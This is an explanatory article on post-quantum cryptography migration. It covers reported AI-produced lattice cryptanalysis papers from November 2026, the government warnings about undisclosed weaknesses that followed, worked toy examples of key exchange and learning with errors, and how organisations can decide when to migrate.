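# Post-quantum migration advice after Anthropic's November 2026 lattice papers

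## What post-quantum encryption is and what happened in late 2026

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) covers public-key encryption and digital signatures designed to resist attack by both large quantum computers and ordinary ones. It replaces RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most secure connections still rely on and which a large enough quantum computer would break. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its first three post-quantum standards on 13 August 2024. According to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, they are mandatory for federal systems, and NIST urged everyone else to start using them too. Migration means finding every place where an organisation depends on the older algorithms and replacing them with the new ones.

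Two separate developments at the end of 2026 gave that work new urgency, and much of the coverage confused them. On 30 November the AI company Anthropic published four papers of AI-found results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main new standards that organisations are moving to. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI had also each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today, in algorithms that organisations are moving away from. They reported these weaknesses to the US government and have not published them. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement of 5 December that the undisclosed findings are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

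### One web connection

Most people see cryptography only as the small padlock in a browser, the example in Ben-Sasson's *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026). When someone connects to a bank, the browser and the bank's server start with no shared secret, and everything they send passes through Wi-Fi networks, internet providers and cables where other people can read it. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, must still give them a shared secret key, in a step called the key exchange.

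An older form of it can be worked out by hand. This example uses the numbers from 0 to 22, which wrap around at 23 as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Everybody knows the starting number, 5. The browser picks a secret number, 3, and sends 5³ = 125, which wraps to 10. The server picks 7 and sends 5⁷, which wraps to 17. The browser then raises 17 to the power 3, the server raises 10 to the power 7, and both get 14, their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 10 and 17, and to reach 14 must work out which power of 5 gives 10. This takes a minute by hand with numbers this small, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do it in any useful time when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Modern connections mostly replace the powers with points on an elliptic curve, because a curve gives the same strength with much smaller numbers, 256 bits instead of about 3,000. The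 usual 256-bit curves are P-256 and Curve25519, whose key-exchange form is called X25519.

The exchange alone does not show who is at the other end. An attacker in the middle could run one exchange with the browser and another with the bank, and read everything while passing it along. The server therefore sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority (an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a web address) vouches for the server's public signing key. The server then signs the messages of the exchange with the matching private key. Only the holder of the private key can make this digital signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. Phones check software updates in the same way. In *AI and encryption*, a commentary in Fortune, Membrey (2026) warns that an attacker who broke the mathematics could impersonate both the bank and the phone's maker.

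Once the browser has checked the signature, both sides switch to symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Public-key methods are too slow for bulk data, so a symmetric cipher, usually AES, encrypts the traffic. The migration changes little here, because the best known general quantum attack on a sound symmetric cipher, Grover's algorithm, only reduces the number of guesses to roughly its square root. A 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ guesses, far more than any machine could make, so administrators usually need to do no more than move from 128-bit to 256-bit keys.

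### What a quantum computer would break

RSA relies on a different problem from the key exchange above. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can work out the private key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems, because both come down to finding how often a sequence repeats.

Factoring 15 shows how this works. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, and this sequence repeats every four steps. The number halfway through the cycle, at the second step, is 4, and its neighbours, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. (With larger numbers, the neighbours usually only share a factor with the target, which is just as good. Some starting numbers fail, in which case one tries another.) For a real RSA key, the sequence is far too long for an ordinary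 computer to follow until it repeats. A quantum computer can hold many positions of the sequence in superposition and use interference between them to find the length of the repeat without stepping through it. The same approach recovers the secret number in a key exchange, whether the exchange uses powers or curves. Longer keys add little protection, because the quantum computer's work grows only modestly with the length of the number.

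Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to do this to a real key. Security specialists use "Q-Day" for the day when somebody can. Data sent today is already at risk because the public half of the key exchange travels over the same line as the encrypted data. Somebody who records a whole connection now can wait until Q-Day, recover the secret from the recorded exchange, derive the symmetric key and read the traffic. This is called "harvest now, decrypt later". Membrey's examples of what is at risk are a merger, a patient's history and a journalist's source, all of which may have to stay secret for ten years. An upgrade next year will protect new connections but not traffic that somebody has already recorded.

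It is hard to judge from outside how much of this recording goes on. A White House executive order of 23 June 2026 warned that foreign actors "may already be" collecting encrypted information for this purpose, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). By 2 December the National Security Agency, which sets the rules for US national security systems, was more definite, writing that adversaries "are already collecting" (NSA, 2026), though its announcement gave no cases. Passive recording leaves no trace on the victim's side, so an organisation cannot find out whether anybody holds a copy of its traffic and has to decide based on how long its data must stay secret.

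Signatures have no such backlog, because a quantum computer in 2036 cannot impersonate a bank in a connection made in 2026. A forged signature does damage only while some device still trusts the key behind it. That may be months for a browser and decades for the firmware of an industrial controller.

### Lattice problems in small numbers

The new standards need a problem that Shor's method does not touch. The one that NIST's main choices use starts from school algebra. Take two secret numbers, x = 4 and y = 7, and stay on the clock of 23. Anybody who knows that 5x + 9y = 14 and 12x + 3y = 0 can find x and y by elimination. Now let the owner of the secret spoil each answer slightly, by adding 1, subtracting 1 or leaving it alone, and publish four such equations:

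- 5x + 9y ≈ 15
- 12x + 3y ≈ 22
- 8x + 20y ≈ 11
- 17x + 6y ≈ 19

Elimination on the top two lines, as if they were exact, gives x = 15 and y = 1, which is far from the secret. Those values also fail on the line 8x + 20y, where they give 2 instead of 11. Elimination multiplies the equations and subtracts them from each other, so the small errors grow with every step until the answer is wrong. With two unknowns, one can try all 529 pairs, and only x = 4 and y = 7 come within 1 of every line. ML-KEM, the NIST standard for key exchange, has at least 512 unknowns on a clock of 3,329, which gives far too many combinations to try.

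The name "lattice" refers to the regular grid of points formed by the answers that exact equations could produce. The errors push the published answers slightly off this grid, so finding the secret means finding the nearest grid point. That point is easy to see in two dimensions, but in many hundreds of dimensions, with suitably chosen numbers, nobody has published a practical method for finding it with an ordinary or a quantum computer.

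Noisy equations can also be used to encrypt messages. The owner publishes the four equations and keeps 4 and 7 private. To send one bit, somebody adds up a few of the equations, say those that begin with 5x and 8x, which gives 13x + 6y ≈ 3. The sender then adds 11, about half of 23, to the right-hand side if the bit is 1, and leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0. Suppose the bit is 1, so the sender transmits 13, 6 and 14. The owner puts 4 and 7 into 13x + 6y, gets 94, which wraps to 2, and subtracts the 2 from 14. The result, 12, is close to 11 and far from 0, so the bit was 1. ML-KEM uses this principle to send a 256-bit secret. In a web connection, the browser sends a fresh set of equations, and the server uses them to encrypt a random secret and sends it back, which gives both sides a shared key. Many browsers already do this in a hybrid with X25519. ML-DSA, the NIST standard for signatures,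 uses related problems to let a signer prove knowledge of a secret without revealing it.

The coefficients in the four equations above follow no pattern, which makes the lattice unstructured. An unstructured table for 768 equations in 768 unknowns has 589,824 coefficients, all of which must be listed. A structured lattice can be described with far fewer numbers, because a rule generates most of the table. One rule shifts each row by one place and flips the sign of the number that drops off the end. If the top row is 5, 9, 2, 11, the next is 12, 5, 9, 2, since −11 is the same as 12 on the clock of 23. The top row's four numbers therefore determine all sixteen. ML-KEM and ML-DSA build their tables from blocks of this kind, each 256 numbers wide, and mathematicians call the result a module lattice. ML-KEM-768 uses three rows of three blocks, so 2,304 numbers determine its whole table. The designers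 of both standards increase security by adding more blocks of the same width.

The regularity makes keys small and computation fast, but an attacker can try to exploit it. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers who call themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes unstructured systems as less efficient but with possibly "fewer avenues for attack". The quantum attack that Anthropic published exploits the structure of structured lattices, but against ML-KEM and ML-DSA in their current form it needs far more computation than attacks already known.

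### The order of events

- 16 November 2026: Anthropic shared its lattice results with several outside cryptographers, some of them members of CIRG.
- By 29 November: Amid rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking, academic and industry cryptographers formed CIRG, whose website listed 21 members, as Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported.
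- 30 November: Anthropic published the four papers and CIRG published its assessment.
- 2 December: NSA advised operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately, and NSA, the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced jointly that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use".
- 2 December: Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle joined Anthropic in backing the government's guidance, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).
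- 3 December: NIST (2026) posted a short statement on what the recent research means for cryptographic security.
- 4 December: Fortune ran two commentaries, one by Membrey and one by the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*.
- 5 December: Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had found the undisclosed weaknesses, and promised to migrate their own systems by the middle of 2027.

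Both Fortune writers have a commercial interest, which the magazine disclosed. Membrey is chief research officer of ExpressVPN, which builds post-quantum encryption into its connections. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption. This kind of encryption allows computing on data while it stays encrypted, and it is usually based on structured lattices.

Confusion began before the papers were published. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims on social media that somebody had broken RSA. On 26 November, Nature ran a story on a possible breakthrough. CIRG's website then appeared with a statement marked as forthcoming, which added to the speculation. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, finds it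 somewhat ironic that a group set up to give measured guidance had this effect. The papers were on a different subject from the rumours, and a government warning two days later was on a third. Geller (2026) reported on the confusion by the next morning in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that people were mixing up the lattice papers with the undisclosed findings. The mistake matters most when interpreting the reassurances. CIRG assessed only the lattice papers. According to Soghoian, NIST assessed the research that Anthropic had reported and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. He takes this to mean the lattice papers and finds nothing in the statement about the private disclosures. The government's assessment that there is no "immediate and widespread threat" does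 cover those disclosures, but it comes from officials and companies who have seen the findings, and outsiders cannot yet check it.

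## What Anthropic's lattice papers found and what they leave standing

Only one of Anthropic's four papers describes an attack. It covers, in the words of its title, "Module Lattices of Small Rank Over Power-of-Two Cyclotomic Rings", the kind of lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use. Both standards generate their tables with the shift-and-flip rule, which is multiplication in a cyclotomic ring. The ring belongs to the power-of-two family when the length of the row is a power of two, such as 4, 8 or 16. Mathematicians call this length the degree, n, and the number of blocks side by side the rank, k. For ML-KEM-768, n is 256 and k is 3.

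The other three papers strengthen confidence in a slower alternative to the two standards, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. CIRG writes that they strengthen the theoretical foundation of this alternative, unstructured-lattice cryptography. That foundation consists largely of proofs that connect the random noisy equations in a real key to older, better-studied problems. In 2005, for example, Oded Regev proved that anyone who could solve such equations efficiently could also use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of lattice problems on which mathematicians had long made little progress. Such proofs don't change key sizes or software, but they give designers a reason to think that randomly chosen keys are not an easy special case.

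Unreleased Claude models produced the research as part of an effort to find out what Anthropic's systems can do. Otto adds that the 16 November drafts went to the US government as well as to outside cryptographers, and Anthropic then published the papers so that other researchers could check them.

### What the Lean proofs establish

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that the HAWK result is easy to check because the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so its finders can share the code and anyone can confirm that it recovers keys.

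Nobody can run the November algorithm, because it needs a large quantum computer and far too much time, so its credibility rests on its proof. Earlier proofs in this field have failed. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm for lattice problems that worried cryptographers for eight days, until two readers independently found an error that Chen could not repair. In August 2026 Daniel Simon announced another. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry soon proved that it could not work, because an early step discards information that later steps need. According to PostQuantum.com's *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), no repair to Simon's analysis could have rescued the algorithm.

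Anthropic released its papers with versions of the proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a step in a proof only if it follows from the definitions and from what the kernel has already accepted, so it catches gaps that a person skimming a long argument can miss. A migration team should therefore not expect the central theorem to fail within a week, as Chen's did.

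But the kernel checks only the formal statement. People still have to judge whether that statement means the same as the sentence in the paper, and Green warns that Lean proofs of subtle speedups are very sensitive to how the theorem is formulated. Richard DeMillo, who co-wrote a well-known critique of program verification in 1979, applies this warning to the lattice papers in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). He writes that formal correctness does not establish every published claim, and he links to a document on "departures" in Anthropic's repository. Anyone who relies on a particular sentence in the papers therefore has to compare it with the formal version.

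A correct theorem about running time can also leave open how much computation an algorithm needs in practice. Suppose a theorem states that an algorithm finishes within C × n³ steps for some fixed number C. The theorem is true whether C is 2 or has three hundred digits, and the kernel would accept a valid proof in either case. To learn whether an attack matters for real keys, somebody has to separately estimate how much computation it needs at the sizes people use.

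### What "quasi-polynomial" means

Anthropic's result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the attacker's work grows as the problem gets larger without limit. CIRG gives the running time, for any fixed rank, as n^O(log n). The exponent is constant in a polynomial such as n³, but here it rises with n, though only as fast as the logarithm of n, which in base 2 goes up by one each time n doubles. This growth is called quasi-polynomial, and it lies between polynomial growth, which computer scientists usually regard as manageable, and exponential growth, on which encryption schemes rely.

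The O in the exponent means "up to a constant factor", and that constant can matter more than anything else in the formula. The table shows the number of steps for four growth rates.

| n | n³ (polynomial) | n^(log n) (quasi-polynomial) | n^(20 log n) (quasi-polynomial, with a large constant) | 2ⁿ (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2¹² | 2¹⁶ | 2³²⁰ | 2¹⁶ |
| 64 | 2¹⁸ | 2³⁶ | 2⁷²⁰ | 2⁶⁴ |
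| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2¹²⁸⁰ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2²⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 4,096 | 2³⁶ | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

The 20 is an arbitrary number chosen for illustration, and none of the entries estimates how much computation Anthropic's attack, or any other, would need. The quasi-polynomial method with 20 in its exponent takes far more steps than the exponential method at n = 256 and still takes more at n = 1,024. It takes fewer at n = 4,096, and its advantage keeps growing as n increases. A paper would describe the running time of both quasi-polynomial methods as n^O(log n), although at n = 256 one takes 2⁶⁴ steps and the other 2¹²⁸⁰.

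The growth rate of an attacker's work determines how much security a larger key adds. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, doubling n from 256 to 512 squares it, from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it grows as n³, as it roughly does for Shor's method, the same doubling multiplies it by only eight. If it grows as n^(log n), the work rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, a factor of about 131,000, compared with 2²⁵⁶ in the first case. CIRG concludes that scaling up the current standards in a certain way would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

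### Why a fixed n of 256 matters

CIRG explains in a footnote that the speedup appears as n, the degree of each structured block, grows, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks. ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 have ranks of 2, 3 and 4, and multiplying each rank by 256 gives the number in the name.

Adding blocks also makes this attack slower. CIRG's fuller formula for the running time is n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k. If that polynomial were k², for example, going from rank 2 to rank 4 would multiply the exponent by four. The real polynomial may be different, but a higher rank still makes the attack slower, which fits CIRG's advice to choose the highest security level an application can support.

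This argument is less reassuring for FN-DSA, a third structured-lattice scheme that NIST selected for signatures. FN-DSA reaches its higher security level by doubling the degree from 512 to 1,024, and the new attack's advantage grows with the degree. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an article for the security firm Trail of Bits, nevertheless considers degrees of 256, 512 and 1,024 all much too small for the asymptotic result to affect deployed keys. He still wants cryptographers to reassess the strength of all three schemes, because the size of the errors, the rank and the modulus (the number at which the clock wraps around) also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

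CIRG then estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. Otto reports 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a 302-digit number, as the minimum. CIRG's members used AI models to help optimise the attack before making the estimate, so it does not depend on a needlessly inefficient version.

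CIRG gives no number for the best earlier attacks, saying only that they are "already far beyond practical reach". The designers of Kyber, the scheme that NIST turned into ML-KEM, estimated in their submission to NIST that breaking the smallest version would take roughly 2¹⁵¹ basic operations on an ordinary computer, with a wide margin of error. A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second would need about six billion times the age of the universe to finish. Even if the new attack needed only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, that would be 2⁸⁴⁹ times as many, and the ratio understates the gap because a quantum operation is far harder to carry out than an ordinary one.

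Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it beats its rivals only on inputs too large to occur in practice. CIRG uses the word for the scale of Anthropic's attack. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography* (2026) reports that the paper also uses the word and calls the method not practical for the settings of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

### What Anthropic did not find

Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or unstructured, and no better quantum attack on the mainstream unstructured schemes. An organisation that has already turned on ML-KEM therefore faces no new danger from existing computers. The long-term doubt is limited to quantum attacks on structured lattices.

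CIRG treats the failed search and the three supporting papers as "meaningful evidence" that unstructured systems will withstand quantum computers. The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on what the searchers tried and for how long, which CIRG asks AI companies to disclose in future. The supporting theorems hold regardless of how long they took to prove, but a theorem about the foundations of a scheme does not rule out a better attack on a particular key size.

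CIRG also mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. These attacks follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and are unrelated to Anthropic's result. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes one, which Smart derived with ChatGPT and explicitly does not present as practical.

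### How specialists read the result

The most dramatic description came from the theorist Aaronson (2026), who wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", because nobody can still consider two of the underlying structured problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, hard for a quantum computer. (LWE, learning with errors, is the formal name for solving noisy equations.) He wrote before the papers were out, working from a title that somebody had guessed with the help of AI models, and said he was assuming the result was correct. In complexity theory "hard" refers to growth rates, and in that sense his description is fair for the lattices in the title. CIRG's description is narrower, covering certain module-lattice problems and some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Aaronson also noted that the constants seemed bad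 enough to make the algorithm impractical even on a quantum computer able to run Shor's method.

DeMillo complained that news coverage presented the work as cracking advanced encryption. *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi called the result very significant, while Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said it would not threaten today's encryption. These reactions are compatible because a result can change what researchers believe about a whole class of problems without making any deployed key less safe.

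Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), published on 1 December, gives two reasons for its title: the attacks need quantum computers that do not exist, and they would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run. The first reason is weak on its own, because post-quantum cryptography has to withstand future quantum computers. The second is much stronger, and CIRG's estimate supports it. Cloudflare has a stake in the question because it has deployed ML-KEM across its network, but its view of the attacks as they now stand matches that of reviewers who had two weeks to study the results.

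According to Otto, Anthropic's own tests of the attack convinced the company that nobody could turn it into a practical danger. The company also said that the findings leave it somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run, although it still counts them among "the strongest public key algorithms available". These statements are compatible. Ryan explains that the most practical attacks so far treat a structured lattice as if it were a generic one. Anthropic's algorithm uses the structure, and even if this algorithm leads nowhere, other people now know that the structure contains something to exploit.

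CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, but leaves open whether they will make the standards themselves easier to break. The calm and worried readings do differ on this point, and the history of algorithms has examples to support both. In 1987 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published an asymptotically fast way to multiply large tables of numbers. Mathematicians improved its growth rate for decades without producing anything programmers would want to use. In factoring, by contrast, John Pollard sketched a method for numbers of a special form in 1988, others extended it to all numbers, and by 1996 a team had used it to factor a 130-digit RSA challenge number.

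The Coppersmith–Winograd pattern looks more likely for the present attack, because the attack's advantage comes from large n and the standards fix n at 256. An improvement would have to remove more than 2⁸⁴⁹ of the attack's work just to match existing attacks, and methods that succeed by letting n grow may not help at 256. But outsiders had known the algorithm for only two weeks, and AI systems had overturned several long-standing beliefs that year about which problems are hard, so it would be unwise to attach a probability to this judgement.

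For somebody running a migration, the figure to watch is the estimated amount of computation needed to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44. A future paper might reduce the growth rate from quasi-polynomial to polynomial and still leave an attack at n = 256 out of reach, though it would get more press than the November result. A paper that kept the same growth rate and cut the constants would get less attention but could be a greater threat to deployed systems. A news report that gives only the growth rate is not enough to justify changing a deployment.

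Ryan advises organisations that already use the lattice schemes to "do nothing" in response to the papers for now. Keeping the same algorithms and keys puts their data at no additional risk, and he thinks a hurried change of keys or settings is more likely to expose data through a mistake. In the longer term, he wants them to prepare for a new key size or algorithm in case standards bodies withdraw the current one. He suggests that organisations still planning a deployment watch for guidance from NIST, and he expected experts to need weeks or months to work out the implications. CIRG more firmly recommends that this second group continue the transition, because a far smaller quantum computation than the one Anthropic described would break the older systems.

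## Whether to migrate now or wait

On 30 November Anthropic reported less long-term confidence in structured lattices, and two days later NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive systems to move quickly to schemes built on them. In the Fortune commentary of 4 December, Membrey concedes that this can look like a contradiction but argues that it isn't. The new encryption's security may be less certain than people had hoped, but a large enough quantum computer would certainly break the old kind. Businesses should therefore switch now, without relying on the new encryption alone.

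Membrey describes two clocks, the progress of quantum hardware and AI, which produced Anthropic's lattice results and the discoveries that companies disclosed to the government. Membrey believes the officials who see no immediate threat in those discoveries, but warns that the next one could be a lot worse and that progress that might once have taken 50 years could now take five. Organisations change slowly, so those that have not moved within five to ten years could be in serious difficulty.

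Membrey's employer, ExpressVPN, gains if readers agree, but the core of the argument doesn't depend on trusting Membrey. A hybrid key exchange keeps the old scheme and adds ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both. Unless the new software contains a mistake, the connection is at least as safe as before, even if somebody later breaks ML-KEM completely. Doubts about lattices are therefore a poor reason to put off adding ML-KEM, though they are a good reason to keep the old scheme running alongside it.

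The argument is weaker on timing. The claim "certain to fail" depends on a machine that nobody has built, and a migration may cost less in five years, once products have improved. Whether to migrate now depends on how soon a break might come and how long the data must stay secret.

### Estimates of Q-Day

A quantum computer's qubits make so many errors that it must combine hundreds of them to get one reliable qubit. Published estimates of how many qubits are needed to break encryption count the individual, error-prone ones. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, Membrey cites estimates of a billion in 2012, 20 million in 2019 and under a million in 2025.

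The last two come from work at Google. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA key in eight hours, and in 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of under a week. Both papers assumed hardware that makes one error in a thousand operations, so the reduction came from better algorithms and error correction, and partly from the longer running time, not from better hardware.

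Lower estimates appeared in 2026. In February the start-up Iceberg Quantum published a design that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits to break RSA-2048, although it relies on links between distant qubits, which engineers find harder to build than links between neighbours. In March Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes. Membrey says the best machines with low enough error rates have hundreds of qubits. An attack would need hundreds or thousands of times as many, depending on the design, and the machine would have to keep working for the whole attack, which takes minutes in some estimates and days in others.

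Membrey's other figure comes from the Global Risk Institute, which asks specialists how likely it is that a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. In its 2025 survey, the average probability of this happening in the next ten years was between 28% and 49%, the highest so far. Each respondent picks a band of probabilities, and the average is 28% if the bands are read cautiously and 49% if they are read generously. Membrey's summary, "up to an almost 50-50 chance", uses the generous reading.

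Most of the respondents work on quantum computing, so they know the hardware well but may be optimistic about their own field. The Swiss NCSC's *Action required in relation to post-quantum cryptography (PQC)* (2024) reports no agreement among experts on whether such a machine is possible at all, let alone when it might be built. The survey is still the best available summary of informed opinion, but a single year taken from it is not a sound basis for planning.

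### Mosca's inequality for two organisations

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo and one of the survey's authors, proposed using these estimates to test whether an organisation can wait to migrate. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some data could be exposed while it still needs to be secret.

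This is because the last message the organisation sends under the old encryption goes out y years from now, just before the migration ends, and must stay secret for another x years. If the break comes before year x + y, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still matters. The organisation must therefore finish migrating by year z − x, which means starting by year z − x − y.

This example compares two invented organisations and assumes for now that the break will come in exactly 12 years. A hospital group sends patient records that must stay secret for 25 years, and it has old equipment at many sites. An online shop needs to protect its order history for three years and rents most of its systems from a cloud provider.

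| | Hospital group | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Years of secrecy needed (x) | 25 | 3 |
| Years to migrate (y) | 7 | 2 |
| x + y | 32 | 5 |
| Latest date to finish (z − x) | 13 years ago | In 9 years |
| Latest date to start (z − x − y) | 20 years ago | In 7 years |

The hospital is too late to protect everything. A record it sends today will become readable in year 12, 13 years before its required secrecy ends, and no later upgrade can protect it if somebody has kept a copy. Speed still matters, because every further year under the old encryption adds another year of vulnerable records. Cutting the migration from seven years to four would protect three more years of patient records.

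The shop has plenty of time only if the date of the break is known, as the calculation assumes. Suppose instead that 12 years is the median, so the break is as likely to come before then as after. If the shop starts migrating in year 7, as the table allows, it will send its last vulnerable order in year 9 and need to protect it until year 12. There is a one in two chance that somebody will be able to read that order before then. Anyone who puts a median date into Mosca's formula and uses all the time it allows takes the same risk.

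To do better, the shop has to consider the chance of an early break. Suppose that chance is 10% within five years, a figure invented for this example, and 40% within ten, which falls within the survey's range. If the shop starts now, its last vulnerable order needs protection until year 5, so the risk is 10%. Waiting five years extends that to year 10 and raises the risk to 40%. The shop can then weigh the extra 30 percentage points of risk against what it would save by waiting.

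Whether Q-Day is eight or fifteen years away hardly matters for the hospital. The records it sends today will stay protected only if the break is more than 25 years away, and all its records will only if it is more than 32 years away.

The formula leaves out how likely anyone is to be recording the traffic and how much harm a leak would do. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, makes this point in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). The NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while Bellovin does not much care who can read his Amazon purchases in 75 years. A shop with a short x and uninteresting data can reasonably accept more risk than a hospital can.

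The migration time, y, is easy to underestimate. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, gives the example of DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures for the internet's address directory. The White House budget office gave federal agencies until December 2009 to adopt it, after they had received guidance and a pilot to practise on. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST can still find unsigned federal domains.

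Signatures have no backlog of recorded traffic, so x does not apply. The organisation has to retire the last device that trusts the old key before year z.

Mosca's formula applies whether the break comes from a quantum computer or an ordinary one. The survey covers only quantum machines, so if an ordinary computer could exploit a newly found weakness in an algorithm, z for that algorithm might be much shorter than the survey suggests. This is why the undisclosed findings matter to the decision.

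### What officials and the labs have disclosed

In its 2 December release, NSA described the discoveries as a threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" and did not name the affected algorithms. The same day, NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) jointly wrote that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from the discoveries (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

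That wording is consistent with a threat that is immediate for only a few targets. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggests that an attack might be barely practical, so that few organisations could afford to run it. Constantin (2026) later reported for Axios, in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, that the AI companies told NSA more computing power could plausibly let them break encryption, which would fit Valsorda's suggestion. Neither the suggestion nor the Axios report is official confirmation.

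The British government said a little more in public. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms now in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse stressed there was no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, so the British confirmation may rest largely on the American one.

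On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Fixing them therefore requires changing the algorithm or its key size, not just patching software. The companies consider NIST's post-quantum standards unaffected because those standards rely on different mathematical principles that do not share the weaknesses. Outsiders cannot yet verify this because the companies are withholding their methods, along with the exact dates of discovery.

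In their joint statement, the eight technology companies strongly supported moving to the post-quantum standards as soon as possible, according to Paoletto (2026) in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The statement contains no technical information. The companies' backing matters mainly because they run many of the browsers, phones and cloud services through which the change will reach everyone else. Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from NSA was "quite rare".

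### Whether the 256-bit elliptic curves are weaker

Because the officials named no algorithm, specialists turned to the technical advisory that NSA published with its release. In it, NSA tells operators to look out for algorithms missing from its two approved lists, CNSA 2.0 and the pre-quantum CNSA 1.0. The examples include EdDSA signatures, pairing-based cryptography, and elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521.

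Valsorda infers that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The wording about curves excludes P-256, and EdDSA mostly means Ed25519, which uses the other common 256-bit curve. Pairing-based schemes also mostly use curves of about that size. RSA is not among the examples, and NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap for root certificates that cannot yet move to ML-DSA. NSA also now permits the hybrid X25519MLKEM768, contrary to its earlier preference, and Valsorda takes this change as a sign of haste. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum algorithm would pose no significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the agencies mention no such advance.

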